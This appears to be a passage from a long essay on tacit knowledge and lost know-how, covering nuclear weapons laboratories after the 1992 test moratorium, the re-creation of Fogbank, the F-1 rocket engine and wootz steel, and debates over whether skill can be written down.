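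The moratorium is only weak evidence that skill decays quickly, partly because the interviewees were remembering events from thirty years earlier. Perhaps nobody understood the effects of ageing in 1958 either, in which case the laboratories would have misjudged them even if the old-timers had stayed. Miller and colleagues nevertheless cited the moratorium when they warned Congress that judgement could waste away in as little as three to five years, although the pause lasted only three years and so could not show what happens in the fifth.

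### After the last test

The second pause has lasted far longer. Los Alamos carried out the last American nuclear test on 23 September 1992, and Congress then imposed a moratorium that later governments kept in place.

Laura McNamara, an anthropologist who spent six years at Los Alamos from 1997, studied what the laboratory lost. Preparing a test took between six months and five years, and another was always on the way. McNamara (2002) writes in *Representing Time* that newcomers learned the work through this cycle and experienced staff used it to demonstrate their mastery. A senior designer complained to her that weapons design had nothing like a bar exam because test experience had always served as one, and he wondered who would certify the experts in future. Gusterson similarly found that tests at Livermore determined who ranked above whom, since they tested people as much as weapons.

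Between 1993 and 1996 Los Alamos hired about 115 scientists and engineers while more than 400 left, according to a government commission quoted in McNamara's *TRUTH is Generated HERE* (2006). The physicists who had designed instruments for underground tests had much less to do, and one of their groups lost most of its members to retirement between 1996 and 2000. McNamara watched a retired man annotate data from a 1980s test. The man explained that many things could affect the quality of such data and that somebody without test experience might not know to allow for them, adding, "This is all in my head."

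But weapons work continued, and the uninvention thesis requires it to stop. In May 1993 the energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, called the laboratory directors to Washington to defend further tests against three physicists who favoured a ban. One director offered to keep the weapons reliable without testing if the laboratories got the same resources as before. This led to stockpile stewardship, a programme that combines computer simulation, inspection of stored weapons and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. Its annual budget began at $4.5 billion and had passed $8 billion by about 2015. The money paid for some of the world's fastest computers and its most powerful laser, and for recruiting and training a new generation of staff.

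The laboratories also tried to replace the old apprenticeship. In the late 1990s, designers at Los Alamos set up a two-year classified course for newcomers, with a thesis and an oral examination by senior designers. Lecturers mixed technical lessons with stories of brilliant rescues and embarrassing failures. McNamara thinks this helped students feel they belonged to the same community as the people who had tested weapons.

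Some of the knowledge changed instead of disappearing. McNamara argues that uncertainty about the ageing weapons led the staff to develop new ways of understanding them. The older knowledge had never belonged to the designers alone. A complicated test could involve hundreds of people, including machinists, geologists and crane operators, and McNamara writes that no single person ever understood all of it.

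Spreading knowledge so widely makes it less vulnerable to the retirement of any one designer. It also means a laboratory can lose an ability while most of its staff are still there, because they no longer practise the job together. The most likely example is the ability to carry out an underground test. In the late 1990s, one senior engineer worried that younger colleagues might not manage a test if one were ordered, and other staff were compiling a guide to who had done what in the last test series.

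Gusterson later gave a much gloomier account of Los Alamos than McNamara's. *Structure, not scientists to blame for Los Alamos failings* (2011) reports that he found morale the worst in the laboratory's history and its ability to look after the weapons substantially weakened. He blamed government policy and poor management. If he was right, a laboratory can decline for reasons that have little to do with tacit knowledge or a test ban, much as Iraq's programme failed under a manager whom nobody dared to contradict.

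### How anyone would know

In 2006 McNamara called the American weapons programmes "remarkably healthy" and wrote that nobody had openly challenged the credibility of the deterrent, although many of the most experienced staff had left. This is evidence about confidence, but not about whether the designers of 2006 could predict a weapon's behaviour as well as those of 1992, and nobody has checked this with a nuclear test.

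MacKenzie and Spinardi anticipated this difficulty. They noted that nuclear weapons had largely escaped the experimenter's regress, because people could argue about why a test had failed but rarely about whether it had. Without tests, the laboratories rely on experts to judge the weapons and on other experts to judge those experts. When Gusterson last visited Livermore, the designers told him that they had great confidence in the weapons because the experiments and the codes supported the same conclusions, and because the designers agreed with one another.

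The experiments do provide some independent check, and their results have not always matched the laboratories' predictions. Livermore's giant laser, the National Ignition Facility, was supposed by late 2012 to get more energy out of a fusion experiment than the laser put in. That year the Department of Energy complained that its shots were producing less energy than the codes had predicted. The facility reached its goal in December 2022, ten years late. The delay shows that expert modellers can be wrong for years about conditions they have not tested. It doesn't mean that the codes are wrong about weapons, because the laboratories had adjusted them against decades of weapons tests.

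A designer who had completed ten years of training by the last test must have started by 1982, probably in his or her late twenties, and would be about 70 today. The laboratories are therefore close to having no working designers with the full experience that designers of the 1980s thought essential. Miller and colleagues expected trouble within five years, but 34 years after the last test there has been no public sign of a serious failure. MacKenzie and Spinardi's longer-range claim concerned a gap of about two generations in which people also stopped making weapons. That has not happened, so the claim remains untested.

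### What the designers stood to gain

Much of the testimony about judgement comes from people who wanted nuclear testing to continue. Miller and colleagues wrote their report because members of Congress had asked whether inspection and rebuilding could replace tests. Some of MacKenzie and Spinardi's discussion of the difficulty of making identical weapons matches that report almost word for word, so it is not independent evidence.

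MacKenzie and Spinardi were aware of the problem and gave two replies. The minority of laboratory staff who favoured a test ban did not deny that tacit knowledge mattered, and neither did the computer specialists, who might have been expected to say that their codes were enough. For example, Ray Kidder, a veteran designer and Livermore's only public dissenter in the late 1980s, argued to Congress that the country could keep its weapons reliable without testing, but his plan relied on the judgement of experienced designers and on replacing old weapons as they aged.

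Some testimony went against the laboratories' interests. In 1993 Los Alamos brought together 22 of its leading current and retired members to discuss its future. One feared that many people would be willing to certify untested weapons, particularly their own designs. Someone suggested that without tests the country should consider giving up its ability to design and certify weapons, and nobody objected. This might have been meant to dramatise the case for testing, but it is unusual for a weapons laboratory to put such a suggestion on record.

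The institutions' own statements are less convincing evidence. Gusterson notes that within a single decade Livermore went from insisting that tests were essential to saying that they were not. Insisting on tests protected the laboratory's main activity in the 1980s, and saying they were not essential earned it a share of the money for stockpile stewardship from 1993. In both periods its managers said that the weapons' reliability ultimately depended on the judgement of their scientists, the one claim that made the laboratory necessary with or without tests.

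Kidder also objected to the new arrangement. He had wanted factories to replace ageing weapons with identical copies of tested designs, which is closer to what Russia does. Under stewardship, scientists change the weapons as they refurbish them, then have to judge whether the changes are safe. If Kidder is right that close copies are possible, the American programme depends more on unwritten judgement than it needs to. Miller and colleagues said they were not possible, and cited the rebuilt warhead that underperformed. But that warhead did explode, and how close a copy has to be depends on how much loss of explosive power the military can accept.

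### Preserving the knowledge

In the early 1990s, the laboratories began archiving their knowledge by scanning documents and filming groups of veterans talking about old projects. McNamara doubted that this would achieve much. She argued that a memo written for a test made sense to the people preparing that test, but that later readers would struggle to know what to do with it once the work around it had ended.

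The archivists also faced a dilemma that doesn't arise in other crafts. Know-how that stays in people's heads is hard to steal, and writing it down makes it easier for both friends and spies to use. In 1999 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* warned that a planned computer network of weapons knowledge would be the most attractive target for nuclear espionage ever created. The laboratories never built it. Training also met political opposition. In 1998 Sandia, the laboratory that does much of the engineering for American warheads, cancelled a design exercise meant to keep its engineers in practice, after critics accused it of evading limits on new weapons.

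Los Alamos has since built something similar to the abandoned network. The spring 2026 issue of the laboratory's magazine (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2026) describes Terrier, a chatbot on its classified network that lets researchers with the right clearance search more than two million documents. Its makers began by interviewing weapons experts and mapping how the important concepts were connected. They now use language models to summarise documents and pick out keywords, because one person would need about 2,000 years to index the collection by hand. Terrier answers questions with passages from the documents instead of a general reply of its own.

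This solves the problem of finding records when most of the people who wrote them have gone. The head of the division that runs the archives gives the example of Rocky Flats, a closed factory in Colorado that made thousands of plutonium cores for warheads and documented its processes in detail. Los Alamos now uses those documents in its own work on making cores. The same official writes that some lessons "can't be found in manuals or databases" and have to be passed on through mentoring, so the laboratory does not claim that its archive is enough. However, the magazine is meant to present the laboratory's work in a good light, so it is not a reliable source on how well the mentoring works.

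Los Alamos revived an experimental ability after an 18-year gap, though doing so took years. In September 2025 it used its proton beam to take a rapid series of images of plutonium in motion, which it had not done at that facility since 2007. One of the two lead scientists had been working towards the experiment since 2016, but much of that time may have gone on safety and engineering rather than on relearning old skills.

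### Forgetting on purpose

A government that wanted to give up nuclear weapons for good might deliberately try to lose the know-how for making them. Ritchie (2023) develops this idea in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, describing a weapons programme as a system of materials, skills, institutions and shared beliefs about what the weapons are for. The programme lasts only as long as somebody keeps paying for it, recruiting people and persuading politicians. Disarmament becomes harder to reverse as more of the connections in this system are broken, and the erosion of tacit knowledge is one part of that process.

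Ritchie places disarmament on a scale. At one end, a country takes its warheads apart but keeps the components and everything else it needs to reassemble them. Further along, it gives up the means of production. At the far end, it might even restrict civilian nuclear power, which would preserve skills and equipment useful for making weapons. He accepts that no point on the scale is completely safe, because a state that wanted its weapons back regardless of time, difficulty and cost could probably rebuild them. He calls his analysis speculative because no established nuclear power has disarmed. The closest case is South Africa, which gave up a small arsenal.

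The American experience since 1992 suggests that a test ban alone would do little to erode design know-how. Designers thought testing was indispensable, but the government responded to its end by spending billions of dollars a year on other ways to train them. For know-how to fade, a government would have to close the laboratories or give them different work, and keep to that decision for decades. Even then, MacKenzie and Spinardi expected the loss only to slow rearmament, perhaps by enough for other governments to discover the attempt in time if they had good intelligence and borders were open.

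## Technologies that were lost and rebuilt: Fogbank, the F-1 engine and wootz steel

The uninvention thesis remains untested for nuclear weapons, but people have stopped making other things, lost part of the know-how and later tried to start again. The closest example, Fogbank, comes from the weapons programme.

### Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in some American nuclear warheads, including the W76, which the Navy carries on submarines. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, began a programme to refurbish the W76 and needed a new supply of Fogbank. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), an audit for the US Congress, reports that the agency had kept few records when it made the material in the 1980s, and that almost all the staff who knew the process had retired or left. The agency had also dismantled the production facilities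 at the Y-12 complex in Tennessee, apart from a pilot plant that could make small amounts for tests.

NNSA saw the danger and made a sensible plan to open a new factory in March 2005, which left at least two years to relearn the process before the first refurbished warhead was due. In the meantime, staff would practise in the pilot plant, and the agency would develop a substitute that was easier to make.

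In 2003 the agency stopped work at the pilot plant to pay for other warheads. After work resumed in 2004, staff learned that certain techniques strongly affected the product's quality. The new factory opened about a year late, partly because the agency and its contractor disagreed about which safety rules applied. It was also the first new manufacturing plant at Y-12 in 30 years, so the people in charge were out of practice at building factories as well as making Fogbank.

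The agency had dropped the substitute almost at once. Computer models in 2000 could not show that it would behave exactly like Fogbank, and the Navy preferred a material that had been through nuclear tests. NNSA was also confident that it could make Fogbank because it had done so before, although it had warned in a review of an earlier warhead programme that the assumption "we did it before so we can do it again" is often wrong.

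In March 2007 the agency discovered problems with the final batches. It launched an emergency effort called Code Blue but missed the September deadline, and finished the first refurbished warhead a year late, in September 2008.

The new Fogbank was too pure. The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* summarises the explanation that Los Alamos published in 2009. Staff had reconstructed the process from historical records and run it in a factory that met modern health and safety rules. Fogbank needed an impurity to work as intended. The original cleaning step had left some of it behind, and a later step depended on it, although nobody had realised this. Modern cleaning removed more of it. After investigators found the cause, the team worked out how much of the impurity the process needed and began adding it deliberately.

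The retired staff could not have explained the impurity's role, because they had not known about it either. They had even seen similar failures in their own time. But a specimen of old Fogbank would have contained the impurity whether or not anyone understood what it did. A sample can therefore preserve information that is missing from both the files and the makers' memories.

GAO put the cost overrun at $69 million. Of this, $22 million went to fixing production and $23 million to reviving work on the substitute. The other $24 million kept Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles the warheads, on standby while it had no refurbished units to work on. Some popular accounts give a total of $92 million, which counts the $23 million for the substitute twice.

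In answers reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), NNSA called the new material "as good as, if not better than, the original product" and said it met its design requirements. But the agency could not give the new batches the nuclear test record that had made the Navy prefer Fogbank.

NNSA also denied that it had ever lost the recipe, though it admitted that the departure of experienced staff had made the work harder. GAO had written that NNSA "had lost knowledge of how to manufacture the material". GAO's description is closer to the truth, because a recipe that yields unusable batches is missing something. But NNSA had never known that the impurity mattered, so it could not have lost that knowledge.

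It is harder to say how much of the delay came from missing knowledge. GAO blamed management, and pointed out that the factory's late opening matched the delay to the warhead almost exactly. Commenting on the audit, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2009) argued that poor planning had mattered at least as much as the lack of trained workers. According to *Curating the Stockpile*, by the disarmament group Nuclear Watch New Mexico, people had used the trouble with Fogbank to argue for designing new warheads instead of refurbishing old ones. Advocates of new warheads therefore had reason to exaggerate how much knowledge had been lost, though NNSA had reason to play it down.

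Bad management explains why the agency had so little time left when the batches failed. Even with another year in the new factory, the agency would still have had to find the impurity, though it might have done so on schedule.

### The F-1 engine

Five F-1 engines powered the first stage of the Saturn V, the rocket that took American astronauts to the Moon. Each produced about 1.5 million pounds of thrust, and 65 of them flew between 1967 and 1973 without a failure. According to a popular story, NASA later lost or destroyed the blueprints and could not build the rocket again. Moon Hoax Debunked's *How is it possible that the Saturn V blueprints have been lost* (2017) describes a version in which the rocket never worked and NASA got rid of the blueprints to hide this.

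The Saturn V blueprints still exist. NASA said in 2000 that it had them on microfilm at the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, and that a federal archive in Georgia also held 2,900 cubic feet of Saturn documents.

However, *Thunder in a bottle*, in The Space Review, describes a search of the archive in Georgia and several NASA centres that found nothing close to a complete set of plans for the Saturn V. No complete set had ever existed; different contractors built the rocket's stages and kept the detailed documentation themselves. Once their contracts ended, they had to preserve it only if the contract required it. The special tools used to make the rocket, some big enough to hold a fuel tank ten metres across, were scrapped.

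The F-1 engine was much better preserved than the rest of the rocket. In the late 1960s its manufacturer, Rocketdyne, began documenting production in case anyone wanted to restart it. The company compiled twenty volumes on the engine and taped interviews with the people who designed and made it, asking which parts were difficult and what tricks they had picked up. Few organisations have tried to record unwritten skill while the people who had it were still available. Complete engines also survived, five in storage and ten on display with old rocket stages.

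In 1992, when NASA was studying a return to the Moon, Rocketdyne worked out what it would take to build an improved version of the F-1. It found 248 employees with F-1 experience and another 76 who had retired but were available. The company estimated that restarting production would cost $315 million in 1991 dollars, almost a third of it for four test engines and a spare. That was less than a fifth of the $1.77 billion cost of the original eight-year development. In a paper that year, engineers from NASA and Rocketdyne estimated about $500 million, including test facilities. They also reported that suppliers existed for all the major parts, according to a summary in a mailing-list message from Gary (2003).

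These estimates came from people who would have welcomed the work, and nobody tested them because NASA never ordered the engines. They aren't absurd, though, since Rocketdyne had restarted production of its engines for the Delta rocket in 1989, after a break of 21 years.

NASA returned to the F-1 around 2012, when it wanted more powerful boosters for a new rocket, the Space Launch System. By then, considerably fewer people had experience with the engine. Young engineers at Marshall took one apart, focusing on the gas generator, a small burner that drives the pump feeding fuel to the main engine. Pearlman (2013), in *Blast from the Past*, reports that they took one gas generator from a stored engine and another, nearly pristine, from the Smithsonian museum in Washington. They scanned the parts to make 3D computer drawings and fired a restored generator for 20 seconds on 10 January 2013. The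 Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *NASA testing vintage engine from Apollo 11 rocket* reports eleven firings in this first series.

Part of the purpose was to train people. A manager quoted in NASA's *World's Most Powerful Engine Blazes Path for Space Launch System Advanced Propulsion* said hands-on experience would make the agency's staff "smart buyers" of engines from industry. Another said NASA had not tested with this kind of kerosene fuel for some time.

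The engineers did not rely on the old drawings alone. 3D Systems' *NASA achieves precise 3D reconstruction of the Apollo F‑1 engine* describes incomplete blueprints, more than 400 major parts and a worry that the team might not reassemble the engine correctly. 3D Systems sells scanning products, so it had an interest in making the drawings sound inadequate. But Crocker (2017), in *Update on Risk Reduction Activities for a Liquid Advanced Booster*, reports that the contractors who took the work further scanned an old fuel pump to find out how its makers had actually built it, then compared the result with the drawings.

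Popular accounts often add that workers in the 1960s adjusted each engine by hand and never recorded the changes. This is plausible, since Crocker calls many parts of the thrust chamber "hand-crafted", and Rocketdyne probably would not have taped interviews about manufacturing tricks if the drawings had contained them all. But Crocker's account of the engine work gives no example of an unrecorded adjustment, so it can't show how much such changes would have mattered to anyone building a new engine.

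Missing suppliers are a separate problem. According to a 2000 Space.com report quoted in the forum thread *Why are there no Saturn 5 rocket plans* (2008), the real obstacle to rebuilding the Saturn V was that nobody made hundreds of thousands of its parts any more. The 1992 finding that suppliers existed doesn't necessarily contradict this, because it concerned only the major parts of one engine, and some of the firms may have closed in the meantime.

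The contractors, Dynetics and Rocketdyne's successor company, fired an original gas generator ten more times in February and March 2013. The results agreed with the Apollo-era data. The tests showed that the hardware still worked and that a new team could run it, but not that anyone could make another.

The contractors later built a new injector, the part that feeds fuel and liquid oxygen into the gas generator. They made its core with a 3D printer, which saved months of machining. When they test-fired the injector in September 2015, the results very closely matched those of the old one. They had reproduced what the part did without recovering the skill of the machinists who made the original. They also cast new pump parts by modern methods.

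The contractors wanted a cheaper engine with fewer parts and less handwork, and never aimed to reproduce the old manufacturing methods. The Space Review argues more generally that NASA would not want to build from the original plans even if it had them all, because welding, machining and materials have changed too much since the 1960s.

NASA cut back the work when money ran short, before the contractors could test the gas generator and pump together. The new parts the contractors finished worked well, but they never built a whole engine. No one knows whether a complete new F-1 would have matched the old one or what it would actually have cost.

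### Wootz steel

Wootz is a very high-carbon steel that Indian steelmakers produced in small ingots. Smiths forged these into blades with a wavy surface pattern, now usually called Damascus steel. Museums have many examples from the sixteenth to eighteenth centuries, but the art of making them died out long ago, leaving nobody to interview and little to study besides the blades and a few partly forged bars.

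Modern metallurgists at first disagreed about what made the pattern. Oleg Sherby and Jeffrey Wadsworth, who worked on steels with very high carbon content, wrote about it in *Scientific American* in 1985. John Verhoeven, a materials scientist at Iowa State University, challenged them in 1987 and began a long dispute, according to Kiel University's *The Great Verhoeven*. Verhoeven worked with the bladesmith Alfred Pendray, so the two could test an explanation by trying to forge a blade.

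Verhoeven, Pendray and Dauksch (1998), in *The Key Role of Impurities in Ancient Damascus Steel Blades*, concluded that the pattern on wootz blades depends on tiny amounts of certain elements in the steel. These elements collect unevenly as an ingot solidifies. When the smith repeatedly heats and cools the metal, hard particles called carbides form in bands that follow this distribution, and the bands are visible on the blade's surface. They inferred that the patterned blades had probably come only from ingots made in parts of India where the ore contained the right impurities. Verhoeven, Pendray and colleagues (2018), in *Damascus Steel Revisited*, single out vanadium as especially important.

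The trace elements were not enough by themselves. Some ingots also contained phosphorus, which caused part of the steel to melt when Pendray forged them hot, and the ingots cracked. Pendray and Verhoeven solved this by packing the ingots in iron scale, the flaky oxide that forms on hot iron, and heating them for 10 to 12 hours at 1,100 to 1,200°C. This gave each ingot a rim of nearly pure iron, which held the molten material inside. Verhoeven and colleagues think that Parisian bladesmiths had never learned this technique.

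They had evidence that Indian smiths did know it. Pendray obtained an old, partly forged bar from the armoury at Alwar in India. When he forged it further, the typical pattern appeared, and a section of the bar showed the same iron rim under the microscope. *The Continuing Study of Damascus Steel* (Verhoeven, Pendray and Dauksch, 2004) describes experiments on bars from this armoury that were about three centuries old. An unfinished object can be more informative than a finished one because it preserves an intermediate stage of the work.

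Verhoeven and Pendray reproduced both the surface pattern and the internal structure of genuine blades. The work took about a decade, from the challenge of 1987 to the results of the late 1990s. The match shows that their method is one way to make such a blade, but the old smiths may have worked differently at some steps. The bar from Alwar makes it much more likely that they did the same for the iron rim.

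Their theory also suggests how the craft could have died out. If traders began to bring ingots made from a different ore, a smith could do everything his teacher had taught him, still get no pattern, and have no way to find out why. After a generation or two without success, nobody would bother to teach the method. The explanation is attractive because it doesn't require smiths to have been careless or too secretive, but confirming it would require evidence that the ore supply changed at the right time.

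Other explanations do not depend on the ore. Firearms were making swords less important in the same period, and cheaper European steel later competed with the Indian product. Smiths may also have kept details such as the iron rim secret, in which case an interruption in a few workshops could have been enough to lose the technique. These causes could easily have combined, since a smith whose customers wanted guns would have had little reason to spend years investigating why his swords had lost their pattern.

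Discover's *Carbon nanotechnology in an 17th century Damascus sword* reports that scientists found carbon nanotubes in one sword. They suggested that vanadium, chromium and other trace metals had helped the nanotubes form. If they are right, these impurities did more than Verhoeven's account requires. But the finding does not explain why the craft ended, and according to the article, nobody knows how the smiths produced the nanotubes.

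Modern smiths no longer depend on a particular ore. Knife Steel Nerds' *Damascus, Steel and Knife Properties* describes how the bladesmith Spencer Sandison makes wootz from purified iron and pig iron, adding a little niobium, which serves the same purpose as the vanadium in the old steel.

### Four things that can go missing

People often describe all three cases simply as lost knowledge, but they involve four different losses.

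| What went missing | Fogbank | F-1 engine | Wootz steel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Almost all experienced staff had left | More than 300 experienced people were available in 1992, and fewer later | Nobody still practised the craft |
| An unrecognised ingredient | An impurity that cleaning removed | None reported | Trace elements in the ore |
| The supply chain | The agency had dismantled the factory | Tools scrapped, many of the rocket's parts out of production | Possibly a change of ore |
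| Demand | Production of the warheads ended | Flights of the Saturn V ended | Possibly fewer buyers for swords |

Only skill is tacit knowledge in the strict sense, because someone has it but has not put it into words. Rocketdyne's manufacturing tricks and the use of the iron rim are both examples. A smith who used the rim could probably have explained it to a visitor, and Verhoeven and Pendray have now published the temperature and how many hours it takes.

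Collins would also count an unrecognised ingredient as tacit knowledge. A simple way to tell it from skill is to ask whether a retired worker could have helped. Someone who had made Fogbank in the 1980s might have saved the new team a lot of time with its equipment, but could not have told them about the impurity. Interviews and mentoring don't remedy this kind of loss. Rebuilders need old samples and should be suspicious of harmless-looking improvements such as better cleaning.

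Fogbank is therefore weaker evidence for the importance of tacit skill than it is reputed to be. The loss of experienced staff slowed the work, but the fault that Los Alamos described was in a step that even those staff had not understood.

When a supply chain breaks, the builder keeps its own knowledge but can no longer order a part. The supplier's workers may have had unwritten skills, but the builder's immediate problem is getting the part. It usually pays somebody to make the part again, redesigns the product or reuses old stock. NNSA reused old stock for another weapon, the B61 bomb. It failed to produce a replacement for one critical material, and could finish the job partly because retired bombs contained some of the original.

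When demand for a product disappears, the skills and suppliers needed to make it often disappear as a result. While somebody keeps buying the product, workers stay in practice, newcomers learn from them and suppliers have a reason to stay in business. Maintaining that capacity without buyers is expensive. The $24 million that kept Pantex on standby for a year paid partly for maintaining its technicians' skills, and it was more than NNSA spent on fixing the fault in Fogbank. The problem also recurs. In 2020, a GAO official quoted by The War Zone told Congress that future warheads would need explosives that NNSA had not produced at scale since 1993.

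Rebuilding can leave people with a better understanding than the original makers had, because a failed copy forces them to look for causes. The first Fogbank workers relied on an impurity by accident, while their successors measure it and add it on purpose. Sandison can choose the trace element in his wootz, whereas Indian smiths could use only the ingots they were given. Modern instruments recorded data from the F-1 in 2013 that nobody had collected in the 1960s, even though the engine had never stopped working. This understanding does not bring back all of the old skill. An eighteenth-century smith who knew nothing about vanadium may still have forged a good blade faster, and spoiled fewer ingots, than anyone who makes wootz today.

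## How unwritten skill gets turned into documents, machines and theory

The people who remade Fogbank, wootz blades and parts of the F-1 engine drew on old files, surviving specimens, experienced colleagues and new explanations. Each of these sources conveys only part of the know-how.

| Carrier | What it takes across | What it leaves behind | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Manual skill, judgement and answers to unexpected questions | Work that colleagues did, and the old workshop | The person retires, refuses to help or can teach only a few people |
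| Sample | The finished result, including features nobody understood | The steps that produced it | Nobody can tell which features matter |
| Document | Facts and instructions that are cheap to copy | Whatever the writer took for granted or could not describe | Readers lack the vocabulary or training |
| Machine | The result of a skill, without the skill | How to design and build the machine | The job changes or the manufacturer closes |
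| Theory | The variables that matter and how they are related | Practical detail | Nobody suspects that the theory applies |

### People

Robert Oppenheimer told an interviewer in 1948 that "the best way to send information is to wrap it up in a person." The historian Douglas O'Reagan quotes the remark in a summary of his book *Taking Nazi Technology* (2019).

Japan had acted on the same idea in the nineteenth century. One of its purchasing agents said the country needed to bring home not only a "dead machine" but a "live machine", meaning a foreign instructor. According to *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution* (Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein, 2025), the government hired 2,400 foreigners to teach or advise, and they provided 9,506 person-years of training, or about four years each. Their pay came to two-thirds of the public works budget in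 1879, so few poor countries could have afforded to learn this way.

People can also adapt what they know to a new place. Studies that the economist Michael Piore cites in *Tacit Knowledge and the Future of Work Debate* describe immigrant builders in Philadelphia who adapted techniques from Mexico to local tools and materials. But some skills depend on the old surroundings. After the Second World War, French officials doubted that it was worth taking German scientists out of their laboratories, because they expected the scientists to be "practically sterile" elsewhere.

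### Samples

A sample of old Fogbank would have contained the crucial impurity, but a sample is much less useful to people who do not know what to look for.

In 1854 an American mission showed the Japanese a working locomotive, a telegraph and cameras. Juhász and colleagues looked for an effect on the language in a large dictionary that records when each word first appeared. Japanese had been gaining about 100 new words a year, and the rate hardly changed in the decade after the Americans arrived. It rose to around 500 a year after the government produced an English–Japanese dictionary in the 1860s, and to more than 1,000 after a larger one in 1871. Vocabulary is only an indirect measure of learning, since a mechanic could have learned something from the locomotive without coining a word, but seeing a locomotive does not teach anyone how to make its boiler.

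A video can show how something is made as well as the finished product. An essay on the blog Nintil gives the example of a cook who can tell when a dish is done but can't fully explain how. Someone who watches the cook make it many times can begin to tell too. The essay hypothesizes that large libraries of such examples, with commentary, could replace part of an apprenticeship, but the evidence for this is only indirect.

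### The economists' dispute over documents

Economists have argued about how much know-how stays unwritten only because nobody has found it worth writing down. Cowan, David and Foray (2000), in *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness*, were sceptical of tacit knowledge. Their argument, as Kimble explains in *Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge*, relies on the idea of a codebook, an agreed set of terms and rules that people use to interpret documents. Cowan and colleagues distinguish knowledge that people have put into words from knowledge that they could put into words but have not. They set aside knowledge that nobody could put into words as "not very interesting".

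Cowan and colleagues also argue that many of the studies that stress the importance of tacit knowledge mistook written knowledge for tacit knowledge. A group of scientists may know its codebook so well that nobody opens it. A visitor who sees them working without a manual might conclude that their knowledge is unwritten, although it is all in textbooks they read as students.

Where no codebook exists, they expect people to write one if the benefits exceed the costs. In *The Economics of Codification and the Diffusion of Knowledge*, Cowan and Foray (1997) divided codification into building a model of the process, creating a language for it and writing the messages. The first two can be expensive, but they make every later document cheaper to produce. Kimble adds that costs stay high while an activity is new, because its codebook has not yet settled. Steinmueller (2022) points out in *Economics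 of knowledge codification* that the line between tacit and codifiable knowledge can move when people invent better ways of recording things.

Johnson, Lorenz and Lundvall (2002), in *Why all this fuss about codified and tacit knowledge?*, replied that the argument fails to separate knowledge about the world from skill. They said that people can rarely write down a whole body of knowledge without losing some of it, and denied that codification is always progress. Nightingale (2003), in *If Nelson and Winter are only half right about tacit knowledge*, rejected both the division of knowledge into tacit and codified and the idea that information technology can convert one into the other. Paul Duguid pointed out that a reader must also understand the codebook. Either it explains itself, which is circular, or it needs a second codebook to explain it, and so on without end.

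A mouse experiment that Nintil discusses supports both sides. The published paper did not specify the "normal diet" that some of the animals ate or name the anaesthetic. The scientists could have added both facts in a line, as Cowan and colleagues would expect. But anyone repeating the experiment would also have to inject mice behind the eye, which would take practice however detailed the paper was.

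The weakness of the sceptical position is that it is hard to refute. If somebody tries to write down a skill and fails, a sceptic can say that the cost was too high. The weapons designer who gave up on his textbook could be an example of either view. Cases where somebody did pay for the writing are more helpful, and governments have twice done so on a very large scale, with apparently opposite results.

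### German technology on paper

After the Second World War, the Allies tried to take Germany's industrial technology, from colour film to butter-making machinery. The American programme screened about 3 billion pages and selected tens of millions to turn into reports for sale.

O'Reagan's *British Postwar Scientific Exploitation, Intellectual Property Law, and Tacit Knowledge* follows the British effort through government archives. The British Intelligence Objectives Sub-committee (BIOS) recruited investigators from industry, gave them uniforms and ceremonial ranks, and sent them to German factories. The investigators then wrote reports for the rest of their industry. BIOS put investigators from competing firms on the same team so that each could make sure the others left nothing out. It sent copies of the reports to public libraries in industrial cities, and the Soviet Union bought every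 one.

Complaints about the reports began within months. In July 1946 an official at the Ministry of Fuel and Power wrote that few if any of the reports contained enough information to introduce a German process in Britain. The textile company Courtaulds had sent a team to a plant at Dormagen, but said only the technicians there could tell it what it needed to build its own. The chemical manufacturers' association complained that "much of the 'know how' is impossible to put into words". That summer the government began letting British engineers spend longer in German plants and requiring fewer reports from them.

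This change was awkward for officials who had wanted to help whole industries. They could send a report to every firm in the country and to Britain's allies, but an engineer's experience mainly benefited his employer. Some officials thought it wrong for the state to help one company acquire another's trade secrets. They went ahead on condition that somebody paid the German firms.

O'Reagan considers whether the reports were simply poor, but says people at the time thought they were the best available. The head of BIOS praised them, though he was hardly neutral, and his American counterpart said he was envious. The best available reports could still have been inadequate. One official noted in October 1946 that reports written by industry alone had been of little value to firms that had not taken part. The firms that complained also stood to gain from a visit, which would give them information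 their competitors did not have.

*Technological reparations in the aftermath of World War II*, Physics Today's review of O'Reagan's book, describes the idea that technology transfer cannot succeed without the human element as a crucial discovery. The letters and minutes are good evidence that officials and manufacturers came to believe this, but weaker evidence of how often a firm could have managed with documents alone.

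### Technical books in Japan

Juhász and colleagues found that documents mattered a great deal. They searched library catalogues in 33 languages for books on industry, technology, commerce, agriculture and applied science. In 1870, 84 per cent of these books were in English, French, German or Italian, and 71 books were in Arabic.

Japanese readers were not much better off. Translators first needed words for many of the things in the books, because Japanese had none. Government translators made new ones from Chinese characters that every literate Japanese person knew. The word for telegraph, *denshin*, combines "electric" and "message". Dictionaries then helped translators use the same word for the same thing. Cowan and Foray call this work language creation. The state did most of the translating, since a publisher could not stop others from paraphrasing a book it had paid for. Among translators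 of technical books between 1870 and 1885 whose careers could be traced, 74 per cent were government employees. The national library's stock of technical books in Japanese grew from 706 in 1880 to 2,823 in 1890.

Japan's exports changed soon afterwards. Manufactured goods made up about a quarter of them until 1883, but around 60 per cent from 1896.

To find out whether the books had contributed to this, Juhász and colleagues asked whether the industries with the most to learn from them grew fastest. They gathered 460 English-language technical books on different industries, mostly from the middle of the nineteenth century, and compared their vocabulary with that of British patent summaries from 1780 to 1852. A computer turned each set of texts into a list of word frequencies, giving less weight to words that appear everywhere. If P is the list for the patents and M the list for one industry's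 manuals, the industry's score is

(P · M) / (|P| |M|)

The score is 0 if the two lists share no words and 1 if they use the same words in the same proportions. Textile yarn had the highest score, 0.146, while raw materials such as lead and nickel scored 0.01 or less. The measure doesn't depend on what Japan chose to translate, so it cannot simply reflect officials' guesses about which industries would do well.

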